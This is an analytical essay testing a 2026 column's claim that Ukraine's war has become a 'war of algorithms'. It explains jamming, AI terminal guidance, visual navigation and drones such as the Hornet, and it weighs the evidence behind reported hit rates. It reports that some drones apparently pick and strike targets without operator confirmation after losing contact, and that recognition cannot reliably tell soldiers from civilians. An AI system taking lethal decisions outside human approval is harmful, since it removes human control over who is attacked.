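# The "War of Algorithms" Thesis on Ukraine's Military AI Industry

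## What does the "war of algorithms" column claim?

The "war of algorithms" thesis holds that in the war between Russia and Ukraine, military advantage is passing from the side with more or better weapons to the side with better software, above all artificial intelligence (AI). The Ukrainian columnist Vitalii Kiro argued for it in a May 2026 opinion piece on the news site Ukranews, titled "The drone war is over. The war of algorithms begins". Kiro also concluded that Ukraine is becoming one of the world's main centres for military AI and for autonomous combat systems, which are weapons that do some or all of their work without a human at the controls.

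Censor.NET, another Ukrainian news site, summarised the column in English in *Ukraine says "war of algorithms" and new era of combat AI have begun* (2026). Searches in Ukrainian, Russian and English did not find the original column, so the account below relies on that summary, which is only a few hundred words long and may omit figures, examples or qualifications that Kiro gave. It cites a source for only one of his claims (earlier press reports citing the Defence Ministry). It also gives no background on Kiro, so readers cannot tell from it whether he is among the many commentators on Ukrainian military AI who also build it, sell it or run it for the state.

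The headline begins "Ukraine says", but the argument is one columnist's opinion. Ukrainian officials do talk about AI in ambitious terms. In March 2026 the Defence Ministry set up a hub called Defense AI Center A1, and the ministry's *AI-driven army* describes the goal as an army in which AI improves data analysis, decisions and strikes at every level. The centre's head, Danylo Tsvok, calls AI "our asymmetric response to the enemy's numerical advantage". Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine Bets on AI* (2026), published the same month as Kiro's column, argues more starkly that AI is becoming a means of survival for Ukraine because it speeds up decisions and keeps weapons working when jamming cuts off their operators. These statements explain what a smaller country needs from AI, and they fall well short of announcing that the drone war has ended.

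### FPV drones, jamming and autonomy

Drones became central to this war partly because Ukraine had less conventional firepower than Russia, particularly artillery. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), explains that Kyiv hoped to offset this with drones, which are cheap and easy to produce. The most important type for Kiro's argument is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed, usually straight into its target. *Artificial Intelligence and Space Technologies* (2025), an interview with the Ukrainian electronic-warfare officer Major Viktor Kordon, states that five drones at up to $3,000 each can destroy a tank worth several million.

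The weak point of a remotely piloted drone is the radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Many drones also need satellite signals to determine their position. Electronic warfare (EW) means jamming or falsifying those signals. *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields*, by the analyst David Kirichenko (2024) in the online journal Lawfare, explains that Russian jammers broadcast on the drones' frequencies at much higher power, so the pilot can no longer see or steer. Some Ukrainian soldiers lost the signal within a mile of take-off. During the battle for Avdiivka, pilots sometimes flew their drones more than 8 kilometres around the battlefield to avoid the jammers, and when Russia opened an offensive in the Kharkiv region in May 2024, one brigade lost all its video feeds. A pilot can hop between frequencies, but software on the other side can predict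 the hops, which is already a contest of algorithms even though no AI is steering the drone.

AI can get around this problem. The pilot marks a target while the link still works, and computer vision (software that finds and follows objects in camera images) then steers the drone over the last few hundred metres without the pilot. A Ukrainian National Guard pilot with the call sign Lexus said his team had added such software to its FPV drones for $100 to $200 each, using models trained by volunteer engineers.

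This is partial autonomy, in which software performs some tasks, such as navigation or the final approach, and people do the rest, including choosing the target. A fully autonomous system searches for, chooses and attacks a target without a human deciding on that target. Nearly everything Ukraine is known to use is partially autonomous. Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in a March 2025 interview with Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not on the battlefield, at least not yet. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that partial autonomy had progressed significantly, especially in the air, but that fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine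 wants an AI-driven army* describes a similar situation in 2026, with software guiding drones in the final seconds and humans still pulling the trigger.

There are reported exceptions. dev.ua's *Fedorov*, the Ukrainian technology site's report of an interview with the defence minister, cites a New Scientist story about successful tests, two years earlier, of fully autonomous drones that picked their own targets within a set radius and killed Russian soldiers. Those drones did not go into wide use, and Kiro's argument does not depend on them. Censor.NET lists three techniques from the column, autonomous navigation, computer vision and AI-assisted guidance, and a drone can have all three while a person still chooses what it attacks. Readers may nonetheless take the phrase "autonomous combat systems" to mean weapons that choose their own targets.

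### Nine claims and how to test them

The summary contains nine claims, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others. Some are descriptive, others are causal, and a few are wholly or partly forecasts.

The column's central claim is that the main technological advantage in war is gradually moving from hardware to software and AI. This is a causal claim, even though it reads like a description of a trend, because an advantage is something that helps a side win. It would be confirmed if units with better software did clearly better than units with similar drones, crews and ammunition, or if results jumped after a software update that left the drones unchanged. It would count against Kiro if the gains kept going to whoever had more drones, drones with longer range, or a mechanical fix such as the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin cable in flight and so has no radio link to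 jam. The column's title is also much stronger than its argument as Censor.NET reports it. A gradual shift could be under way while hardware still mattered more, but "The drone war is over" is much harder to defend, since the algorithms in question run on drones.

Kiro's claim that navigation and guidance software makes FPV drones significantly more effective, even under active Russian EW, is also causal. In principle it is the easiest of the nine to test. A good test would compare one model of drone with and without the software, in the same jammed sector during the same weeks, with pilots of similar skill, and would count every launch, including the drones that never arrived. A demonstration on a manufacturer's test range would be much weaker evidence. If both groups hit equally often, or if most misses came from bad weather and inexperienced pilots, the effect would be small or absent.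 Some in the Ukrainian military expect it to be large. dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence in FPV drones will make traditional electronic warfare useless* reports the view that short-range jammers will lose their relevance once AI-controlled FPV drones reach the front, so defenders should concentrate on detecting launches early. This lends some support to the mechanism, but it is a prediction without hit rates to back it.

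According to the summary, Ukrainian organisations hold millions of hours of combat footage from thousands of drone operators, showing camouflaged vehicles, night attacks and artillery at work, and this forms a unique dataset for training military AI. An audit of the archive would settle the number of hours. The claim that the dataset is unique seems doubtful, because Russian pilots film the same front from the other side. The thesis depends on an unstated causal claim that the footage produces better weapons. A model learns from annotated frames, single images in which someone has marked and named the objects, so raw hours may overstate what developers can use. The best confirmation that the footage helps would be a model trained on the archive that clearly outperformed one trained without it. Kiro has some support for thinking that data is the scarce ingredient. Fedir Martynov of the Ukrainian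 manufacturer TAF Drones told Kirichenko in 2024 that the bottleneck was training data and not the algorithm.

Kiro makes descriptive claims about the speed of two Ukrainian AI platforms. The first, Avengers, recognises enemy equipment within seconds. It is an automatic identification system whose development Maksym Korzhenevsky led from the start of the full-scale invasion, according to dev.ua's *We did something we never dreamed of in 2022*. The second, Griselda, automates the analysis of intercepted communications and passes the results to command systems, according to the summary; The Gaze's *How AI Is Transforming Modern Warfare* describes a wider intake that includes satellites and drones. Anyone with access to Avengers could time its recognition speed. But recognition is only one step, and the useful measurements are the total time from first sighting to strike and the error rate,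 such as how often the software mistakes a decoy or a burnt-out wreck for a working tank. Fast recognition changes little if analysts have to repeat the work or if the real delay is the wait for a free drone.

The column claims that Ukraine has cut the cycle for military technology from years to several weeks, with developers updating their algorithms after each change in Russian tactics or jamming. This is a descriptive claim, and whether it holds depends on how the cycle is measured. A fair measure runs from the change in Russian methods to the point when troops have a working response. If a developer releases an update in two weeks but brigades receive it four months later, the adaptation was not quick. Testing the claim would also require a sample that includes slow cases and failures, since people tend to tell journalists about the quick successes. Even if the cycle does take only a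 few weeks, Ukraine has no advantage in speed if Russia adapts just as quickly.

Kiro's case for Ukraine as a world centre rests on foreign companies and on Brave1, the state defence technology cluster that funds, tests and connects developers. Censor.NET's summary credits Brave1 with bringing together hundreds of defence and AI projects, and The Gaze puts the number it has supported at about a thousand. Both figures count projects, which are much easier to accumulate than weapons in service. The foreign companies are Palantir Technologies (American data-analysis software), Rheinmetall (German arms), Baykar (Turkish drones) and Shield AI (American software for autonomous aircraft). The summary calls them "partners and investors" without specifying which are which. These facts are easy to check, but "centre" is a ranking, and confirming it would take evidence of contracts, sums invested, exports,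 and foreign firms doing their engineering in Ukraine. Less flatteringly, the companies may come to test products under fire and keep the design work and profits at home. Martynov said in 2024 that American companies had asked him about field-testing weaponised drones, and he called Ukraine's battlefield "the proving ground". A proving ground is not necessarily a centre of development, though Ukraine could well be both.

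The column also mentions the launch of the Line of Drones, a project to create a large unmanned zone along the front. Ukrainian media had already reported the project's existence, citing the Defence Ministry, but whether the zone comes about is a forecast. The term "unmanned zone" is also loose. It might mean a strip that Russian troops cannot cross alive, or one that Ukraine holds without putting its own soldiers there. Something like the first is partly in place. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, said in an interview reported in InternetUA's *Військовий пояснив, коли дрони з ШІ стануть масовими на війні* (2026) ("A soldier explained when AI drones will become common in the war") that drones already take part in everything within about 15 kilometres of the line of contact. The test would be whether Russian infantry still gets through. However, human pilots could produce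 such a zone without any AI, so its success would be better evidence for the drone war than for a war of algorithms.

Kiro expects Ukraine to have a global advantage in combat-tested AI and defence technology after the war. No one can check this yet, but early signs would be foreign armies buying Ukrainian software in quantity, and models trained on this front working in other terrain against other equipment. The forecast is also in tension with the claim about adaptation. If algorithms need new versions every few weeks because the enemy keeps changing, then much of their value comes from fresh contact with that enemy and should fade when the fighting stops. Ukraine might keep the skill of updating quickly, along with the people who have it.

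The last claim, and the only reservation in the summary, is that Ukraine is short of specialists in military AI, robotics and autonomous systems. This is a descriptive claim that can be checked against vacancies, salaries and delayed projects. If the shortage is severe, it limits most of what the other claims describe, since the same people annotate the video, write the updates and staff the companies that are supposed to lead the world.

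### Earlier versions of the thesis

Little of this was new in May 2026. Kirichenko had written in December 2024 that AI was gradually turning the war into "a battle of algorithms", and he also put the phrase "clash between algorithms" in quotation marks. His article already described guidance software as the answer to jamming, battlefield footage as Ukraine's edge over Western developers, and foreign firms arriving to test their products. It went further than Kiro's column on swarms, reporting that the Ukrainian company Swarmer was building software to coordinate groups of drones, on the grounds that people can barely manage 10 or 20 at once.

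Kirichenko also included doubters' views, which Censor.NET's summary omits. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, pointed out that machines break down and that people have to repair and redeploy them. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College said that fully autonomous drones would not be a silver bullet, and that Ukraine risked its international legitimacy if it did not train its models to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

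At that date the thesis went well beyond actual practice. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (November 2024) found AI in experimental deployment and overwhelmingly in supporting roles. Seven months later, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described a race to develop AI drones whose benefits still lay ahead. The claims also grew stronger as people repeated them. In the 2024 article, Brave1's AI lead, Max Makarchuk, projected that AI could raise the hit rate of FPV drones to around 80 per cent. The introduction to Kirichenko (2025), a later piece for the War College's online journal War Room, presents this projection as a result already achieved, an error that may also appear elsewhere.

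Kiro's column went further and declared the old phase finished, but officials who spoke a few weeks later did not. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN in June 2026 that "the next step is drone autonomy", in which cheap drones will look for targets and destroy them. According to dev.ua, Fedorov reasoned that Russia could not yet counter Ukraine's medium-range strikes but eventually would, and Ukraine would then need something new. He therefore sees full autonomy as something to prepare for that point.

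Tsvok, the AI chief, gave a similar timetable that month, predicting that if the fighting goes on, a "war of operating systems" with Russia will come within three to five years. ForUA's *Штучний інтелект сформує нову модель ведення війни* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence will shape a new model of warfare") adds this forecast to its report of his Reuters interview. In the Reuters article, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), Tsvok says that the system with more data and a better understanding of it will gain the advantage. This is close to Kiro's thesis but puts more weight on data than on algorithms. The centre Tsvok runs does not treat full autonomy as the goal, as indicated by the title of his LB.ua interview, *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026).

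In the autumn, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR (Kakissis, 2026). In November, Firsov said that such methods were only emerging in the armed forces. He expected wider use of AI and autonomy in a year or two and a completely different war in three to five. Most of these speakers have some reason to make Ukrainian AI sound advanced, because they run it, fund it or want allies to pay for it. Since even they still use the future tense, the column's title looks premature, although everything they said is compatible with a gradual shift like the one in Censor.NET's summary.

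The thesis also has supporters outside Ukraine. Gillian Tett of the Financial Times argued in September 2026 that the West must hurry to catch up with Ukraine on AI in combat. Nikolenko (2026), in *Україна вже тестує війну майбутнього* ("Ukraine is already testing the war of the future"), describes Tett's main example, the Delta system, which merges drone video, satellite images and sensor data into one picture of the battlefield.

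The most telling parallel is an opinion piece that Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at the Russian drone developer TsKBR, published in the newspaper Izvestia on 10 June 2026. Its title, *Битва алгоритмов* ("Battle of algorithms"), is almost the same as Kiro's, and Kuzyakin (2026) argued that server rooms as well as trenches now decide the outcome. Censor.NET's summary of Kiro mentions Russia only as a source of jamming and changing tactics, never as a developer of AI. Kirichenko was more careful in 2024, with several paragraphs on Russian AI drones and on Moscow's plan to raise drone production nearly tenfold, to about 1.4 million that year. The omission matters because Kiro does not separate the claim that software is becoming the main source of advantage in this war from the claim that Ukraine has a lasting lead in it. The first claim may well be true even if Ukraine has no such lead.

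## How does a drone find its way and its target without a radio link?

Kiro claims that software keeps FPV drones effective even where Russia is jamming heavily. Whether that is plausible depends on what a drone loses when it is jammed and how much of that a camera and a small computer can replace.

Maksym Teftul, who is responsible for electronic warfare products at the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, told the news agency RBC-Ukraine in July 2026 that jammers disrupt receivers. One receiver on the drone picks up the pilot's commands and the satellite signals, and another in the pilot's console picks up the video. A receiver can only detect a signal that exceeds the background noise by a certain margin, so the jammer raises the noise until that margin disappears. Losing either the commands or the video is enough to put the drone out of action. Spoofing falsifies the satellite signals,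 so the drone calculates a wrong position and strays off its route.

Visual navigation lets a drone reach the target area without satellite signals, and terminal guidance lets it finish the flight if it loses the link that carries commands and video. A drone can have one without the other. This is easy to forget because, as the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* points out, people in the Ukrainian weapons business often use "AI" and "autonomy" interchangeably.

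### Terminal guidance

Kakissis, reporting for NPR in October 2026, watched the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law test a drone without explosives outside Kyiv. The Lupynis-10-TFL-1 is a small FPV aircraft with an onboard computer that takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight. A pilot flew it by hand towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his monitor and saw a red flash, which meant that the drone had locked on. Then he let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

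To the pilot this is a single action, but the software does several jobs. One is finding objects in the picture, which it does with a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of giving it explicit rules. The network in the Lupynis was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. It marks the regions of each video frame that resemble its training examples. CSIS distinguishes detection, which establishes that something is there, from classification, which estimates whether it is a vehicle, a person or a building.

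The pilot then picks one of the objects, and the software has to find it again in every new frame. This is difficult because the car and the drone are both moving, and the car grows in the picture as the drone gets closer. Simple systems look for the same patch of pixels in each frame, which works until the car drives into shadow or passes behind trees and the patch changes. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his company's main improvement is software that recognises the object itself, so it can keep tracking it through shadow and foliage.

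The drone then has to steer to its target. If the car drifts from where it should be in the picture, the drone turns to correct, and keeps correcting until it arrives. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, Azhnyuk considers steering harder than recognition, especially at high speed. He was talking about interceptor drones. Their targets are harder to hit than a car on a dirt road because they are aircraft moving in three dimensions, and the interceptor has to fly through thin air, strong wind and the turbulence the target leaves behind.

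This technology is ordinary. The Kyiv Independent compares lock-on to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years, and reports that The Fourth Law's vision module costs roughly $70. Azhnyuk, whose earlier company sold pet cameras, described his drones to NPR as "just sort of calculators".

Terminal guidance is valuable militarily because jamming is often strongest near the target, since armies often mount jammers on the vehicles they want to protect. The pilot's own signal is also weakest there, because the drone is far away and flying low, with hills, buildings or the curve of the earth in between. A pilot without terminal guidance therefore tends to lose the picture in the last seconds, when steering matters most. Once Professor's drone had locked on, it no longer depended on him or on any signal that could be jammed, so even a full-power jammer on the car would have made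 no difference.

The radio link still has to last until the drone locks on to its target. A truck-mounted jammer with a range of 200 metres, for example, won't stop a drone that locks on at 500 metres. But if jamming covers several kilometres of the front, the pilot never sees a target to select. Terminal guidance alone would have done little for the Ukrainian soldiers in 2024 whose drones lost signal within a mile of take-off.

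Developers therefore want to lock on from further away. At an earlier Fourth Law test near Kyiv, attended by the American news site WhoWhatWhy, the target was an old Lada behind metal nets, and an employee called for an attempt from 200 metres. CSIS reported in 2025 that recognition range had increased from 300 metres to about a kilometre on average in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because recognising a tank at a kilometre is a different task from holding on to a moving car through a dive. A truck a kilometre away also covers only about a quarter as many pixels as the same truck at 500 metres, so the software has much less detail to work with.

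The Fourth Law's module can also partly handle jamming that starts earlier in the flight. Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes a cruise mode, in which a drone that loses its link to the pilot keeps flying along the same path until control returns. This should get the drone through a jammed area if the jamming ends before the drone reaches its target.

The NPR test shows the mechanism but is weak evidence for much else, because the company ran it, its employee drove the car, and the drone had only one vehicle to follow. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, said in an August 2026 report by the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal that drones with elements of autonomy can finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut the link. The Fourth Law had released footage of combat strikes in July 2025, but the company chose which strikes to show.

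### Visual navigation

A drone that has to fly 100 kilometres before it sees its target has a different problem, which is knowing where it is. Without satellite navigation, it can match landmarks on the ground to a map, or work out its position by tracking its distance and turns since launch. The better systems do both.

To navigate by landmarks, the drone compares stored images of the terrain with what its camera sees below and takes the best match as its position. Each match gives a new position, so earlier errors don't build up. But the ground must have distinctive features, and the stored images must be recent enough to resemble it. Large, similar fields offer little to match, and snow, ploughing or a few months of shelling can change a landscape considerably.

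A drone can also estimate its position by tracking its own movement. Its software picks out distinctive points on the ground, such as the corner of a roof or a bend in a track, and finds them again in the next camera frame. It uses their shift and the drone's height to calculate how far the drone has moved and in what direction. Motion sensors fill in what the camera misses, and engineers call the combination visual-inertial odometry. NASA's Ingenuity, the small helicopter that flew on Mars, oriented itself by images of the surface because Mars has no navigation satellites. Drones that work on a similar principle are nicknamed "Martians", according to The Insider's *General AI*, an August 2026 survey of the Ukrainian military's use of AI.

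Errors build up with this method because each position is calculated from the one before. If the software overestimates each movement by one per cent, the drone's calculated position is 100 metres out after 10 kilometres and a kilometre out after 100 kilometres, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. A heading error of one degree puts the drone almost 900 metres to one side after 50 kilometres. Random errors build up more slowly because they partly cancel. A hundred of them typically add up to about ten times a single error, compared with a hundred times for identical errors. Real systems have both kinds. Only an outside fix, from a satellite or a recognised landmark, can set the accumulated error back to nearly zero.

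The Ukrainian manufacturer Perun gives an error of up to 5 per cent for its AI-based optical navigation, according to razomua.media's *Drone That Cannot Be Jammed*. If that means 5 per cent of the distance flown, which is a common way to express such errors, the drone could be 500 metres off after 10 kilometres and 5 kilometres off after 100. That is tolerable on a short flight, but on a long one the navigation would be useless without landmarks along the way. Perun also advertises that its drone detects spoofing by itself and then stops relying on the satellites. A drone that tracks its own movement could detect spoofing by comparing its satellite position with the position estimated from its camera. If the two suddenly differ by 20 kilometres, the satellite position is probably wrong.

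Height also affects visual navigation. Skydio, an American drone maker with about a thousand aircraft in Ukraine, told CSIS that its visual-inertial system at first worked only below 30 metres, because the ground seen from higher up had too few features to follow. Better software and more data raised the limit to 300 metres. This is one of the clearer cases of software changing what an aircraft can do, although the Skydio drone carries more and better cameras than an expendable FPV drone could.

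A test in western Ukraine shows how a drone might combine navigation and targeting on a long flight, and how this can fail. According to the Kyiv Independent, the American company Shield AI and the Ukrainian company Iron Belly sent a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, towards a civilian car. It brought back images of the route and of the car from every angle. A cheap attack drone, the D4, was given these images and used its own camera to follow them to the car. Shortly after launch, light rain blurred the camera, and the D4 flew off course for some 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and it eventually corrected itself and found the car. Still, light rain was enough to cause the error, and 20 minutes is a long time to be off course over enemy territory.

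A navigation error of a few hundred metres need not ruin an attack if the drone has terminal guidance, because it only has to get close enough to see its target. But in The Fourth Law's system a person selects the target, and a drone deep behind Russian lines may have no link to a person when it arrives.

### The Hornet

The Hornet, a small fixed-wing attack drone, reportedly closes this gap. Ukraine uses it against Russian supply routes, including the roads to Crimea. Its American manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy (earlier names include Swift Beat and Project Eagle), belongs to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

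According to The Insider, the Hornet's software compares the camera image in flight with reference images of military equipment. It can also use size, the black number plates on Russian military vehicles, the tracks vehicles leave behind, and the letters V and Z that Russian forces paint on their equipment. It ranks targets by importance based on such details and proposes a choice, which the operator only has to confirm or reject. The operator therefore has a smaller role than Professor, who looked at the scene and picked a car himself.

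The Hornet navigates by satellite and by the optical and inertial methods above, so it can fix its position from images of the terrain when the satellite signal is gone. Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets* also reports that it can fly without GPS. A few hundred metres from the target, it locks on and dives by itself, and The Insider states that most vehicle-mounted jammers are ineffective against it in this mode. The newsletter Trench Art explains that jamming only works against weapons that depend on satellites or a remote operator. Russia had covered the truck routes around Donetsk with jamming, and Ukraine used the Hornet to get through it.

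The Insider also claims that if a Hornet loses contact with its base, it selects a target and attacks it on its own. A drone that does this is fully autonomous for the rest of its flight, although people have already made decisions such as where to send it and what kinds of vehicle it should look for.

The Insider names no source for this claim, but an officer whose unit uses the drone supports it. The officer, who serves in the Azov Corps, a large formation of Ukraine's National Guard, spoke anonymously in June 2026 for The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Asked about AI on the Hornet and another drone, the Darts, he said it can recognise the type of target and engage it without the operator, which lets a crew launch several drones at once. He added that under his unit's policy, only the operator decides whether to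 strike. United24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, cites the German newspaper BILD for a similar procedure, in which the software highlights objects and an operator approves the target over a Starlink satellite connection.

These accounts are consistent only while the connection holds. An operator who has lost contact cannot approve anything, so a rule that the operator always decides would require the drone to break off at that point. If The Insider is right that the Hornet carries on regardless, then either Azov has set up its drones differently or its policy does not apply once the link is lost. The officer's remark that the whole process can run without a human "if necessary" does not settle which.

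The usage figures don't show how often drones strike without an operator's confirmation either. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source as saying that most Hornet strikes over three months used AI guidance and targeting. That phrase covers both strikes that an operator confirmed and strikes that nobody confirmed. "Autonomous" can mean even less, since it can describe a drone that follows a stored route without choosing its target. The same report quotes a Russian security source who told the state agency TASS that most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly autonomously along pre-programmed routes.

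Better evidence may be slow to arrive. According to an August article in Small Wars Journal (2026), a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators have little to examine after an attack. The manufacturer does not publish even general specifications, so Militarnyi's *American Hornet* relies on Russian examinations of the wreckage and on press reports. The press reports disagree about price and range. BILD's source put the price below €5,000 and the range at up to 100 kilometres, while The Insider gives a price of $10,000 to $11,000. The Azov officer said that the basic version flies 50 kilometres and that units modify it themselves to reach 250. When even these figures are uncertain, it would be rash to treat a single sentence about the drone's behaviour after losing contact as established. There is good evidence that the Hornet can attack without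 an operator, but how often it has done so is unknown.

The Fourth Law has been more cautious, at least in its products. "Search and destroy" without a pilot is the third of five stages in its public road map. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the company had launched products for only the first two, terminal guidance and a module that aims bombs at a target the operator has designated. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer with the National Guard called the existing technology "task-level autonomy", meaning separate functions such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. Another, with the call sign Walrus, said both sides were already capable of more autonomy but did not use it widely, and he expected its use to grow within 18 months.

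Russia's use of such drones has grown too. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the debris showed that the drone had used AI to select its target autonomously, according to the introduction to an October interview in LB.ua. In the same month, debris from a Russian Lancet drone, reportedly with AI guidance, fell in central Kyiv. Such drones search for targets using stored images and need no control signal, according to the retired Ukrainian major Oleksii Hetman, cited in TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*. The Hornet uses broadly the same method, which both Ukrainian and Russian jammers struggle to counter because there is no control signal to block.

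### Limits of onboard recognition

All these systems depend on camera images instead of radio. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that degrade both ordinary and infrared cameras, and notes that dense urban areas confuse even sophisticated software and well-trained operators. Radar and acoustic sensors can help, but they have their own weaknesses. Bad weather may still ground a drone that jammers can't stop, and better algorithms only partly solve this problem.

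A neural network also recognises only what resembles its training examples. CSIS's Kateryna Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian systems can tell a tank from a person but not much more. Distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, remained unsolved, partly because most of Ukraine's footage came from cheap analogue cameras. The Insider's description of the Hornet, with its attention to number plates and painted letters, suggests that vehicle recognition has since become finer, but reading number plates does not help identify people. A pilot choosing the target can compensate for this weakness, but not after the link is lost.

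Russia has tried to exploit these limits by painting its trucks. In the weeks before The War Zone's interview, pictures appeared of Russian army trucks with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over their usual dark green, even on the wheels and tyres. Presumably the aim is to stop a network trained on plain trucks from recognising patterned ones. This may work until developers have enough pictures of the patterned trucks to train on. After that, the patterns could make a truck easier to pick out, because hardly any civilian vehicle has them. The Azov officer said that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet but might find one within a month or so.

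Decoys exploit the same weakness in the opposite way, by presenting the software with something that does resemble its examples. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery. Honcharuk, Makodzeba and colleagues, of the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian-American defence initiative, write that decoys closely resemble the real thing at the distances from which drones usually see them. CSIS names decoys as one of the most pressing problems for automatic recognition, but it also credits AI with seeing through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Both can be true of different decoys, or of the same decoy before and after a software update. Software does have one disadvantage, which is that a decoy that fools one copy of a network will probably fool all the others, while two pilots may judge a suspicious tank differently.

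According to LB.ua's summary of its interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, The Fourth Law's communications director, he explains why electronic warfare may lose its effectiveness against AI guidance and what dummy targets achieve. The headline leaves open whether such a system can really be deceived. Savanevskyi's company sells the guidance, so he has reason to stress the failings of electronic warfare, but the point about jamming follows from how lock-on works. The effect of decoys is harder to predict from first principles because it depends on what a particular network has learned and what the other side has built that month.

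Finally, the computer has to be small and cheap, because in most attacks it blows up with the drone. ChatGPT and similar systems run in distant data centres, which a drone can't reach when it most needs autonomy. Ukrainian developers therefore train small models for narrow tasks, which run on inexpensive chips and are quick to retrain when conditions change. Such models suit a weapon like the Lupynis, which sells for about $480, but they limit what the drone can recognise and how well it handles the unexpected. Azhnyuk, who wants full autonomy more than most, told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations were already feasible but that "massive deployment" was a very different challenge. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of Sine Engineering, which makes guidance software for drones, said his company was not pursuing full autonomy.

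Some defences don't depend on disrupting signals or target recognition. Along the supply roads, Russia has put up nets, posted observers, flown interceptor drones and stationed men with shotguns every 50 metres on critical stretches. The Azov officer estimated that EW makes up only about 10 per cent of the effort against drones and said it was a misconception that jamming is the main defence. If so, a drone immune to jamming still faces most of the defences. But he was describing a campaign in which Ukraine was already using Hornets in large numbers, and Russia may have stationed men with shotguns along the roads because its jammers had stopped working.

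## How much more often do AI-guided drones hit, and how common are they?

AI guidance probably raises the share of FPV drones that hit their targets, and it is cheap enough that even a modest improvement would cover its cost. But nobody seems to have published a field comparison of drones with and without it, and the most quoted figure, a rise from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent, began as one official's forecast. It is also unclear how common such drones are. Ukraine had few of them in 2024 and many more by the autumn of 2026, though they were probably still a minority of its drones.

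### Where the hit rates come from

The 80 per cent figure comes from a Reuters report of July 2024, Hunder's *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones*, which the Kyiv Post republished. In it, Brave1's Max Makarchuk said that most FPV units were hitting their targets with 30–50 per cent of their drones, that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 per cent, and that these rates were constantly falling. He projected a rate of around 80 per cent for AI-operated drones. The article mentions no test, type of target or number of flights behind any of these figures. Makarchuk was well placed to hear units' reports, but his job was also to promote the technology.

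Reuters repeated the figure in November 2024, still as a prediction. The Christian Science Monitor's reprint of that report, *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, opens with a summary line saying that automated pilots were far more likely to hit in "early tests", but the text below it describes no such tests. The War Room article by Kirichenko (2025) presents the forecast as an achievement in both its introduction and its body, but describes no measurement. Its numbers are identical to Makarchuk's, so it almost certainly adds no new evidence.

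CSIS gave a different estimate in 2025, that AI guidance raises the hit rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Its report drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell guidance software. Front-line operators gave some support for the lower range, telling CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10–15 per cent of the time. The key findings don't specify a test, a set of targets or a comparison group for the 70–80 per cent figure.

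The numbers also look like rough estimates. CSIS sums them up as strikes becoming three to four times more likely to succeed, but the midpoints of the ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, imply a fivefold increase. CSIS adds that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, but this may not be separate evidence. A drone that hits 10–20 per cent of the time needs five to ten launches per hit on average, and one that hits 70–80 per cent of the time needs fewer than one and a half, so one set of figures could have been calculated from the other.

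Makarchuk and CSIS also disagree about how well human pilots do. Makarchuk said most units hit 30–50 per cent of the time, while CSIS's operators gave that range only for highly skilled pilots. If AI-guided drones really hit 80 per cent of the time, the improvement is roughly twofold from Makarchuk's starting point and more than sixfold from the lower one CSIS heard at the front. In 112.ua's *Half of Ukrainian drones do not reach their target*, an officer called Lex gave a normal success rate of 30–35 per cent, between the two. His brigade, the 92nd, includes one of Ukraine's best-known drone units, so it may not be typical.

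What counts as a hit also varies. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably strike a tank but not necessarily where the armour is weakest. A skilled pilot may hit less often but destroy more of the targets he hits. In heavily jammed areas, it can also be hard to know whether a drone hit. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, had sold over 15,000 units of its guidance software by November 2024, but the company's Dmytro Vovchuk told Reuters that it could not always confirm strikes visually. It was sure of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on logistics targets.

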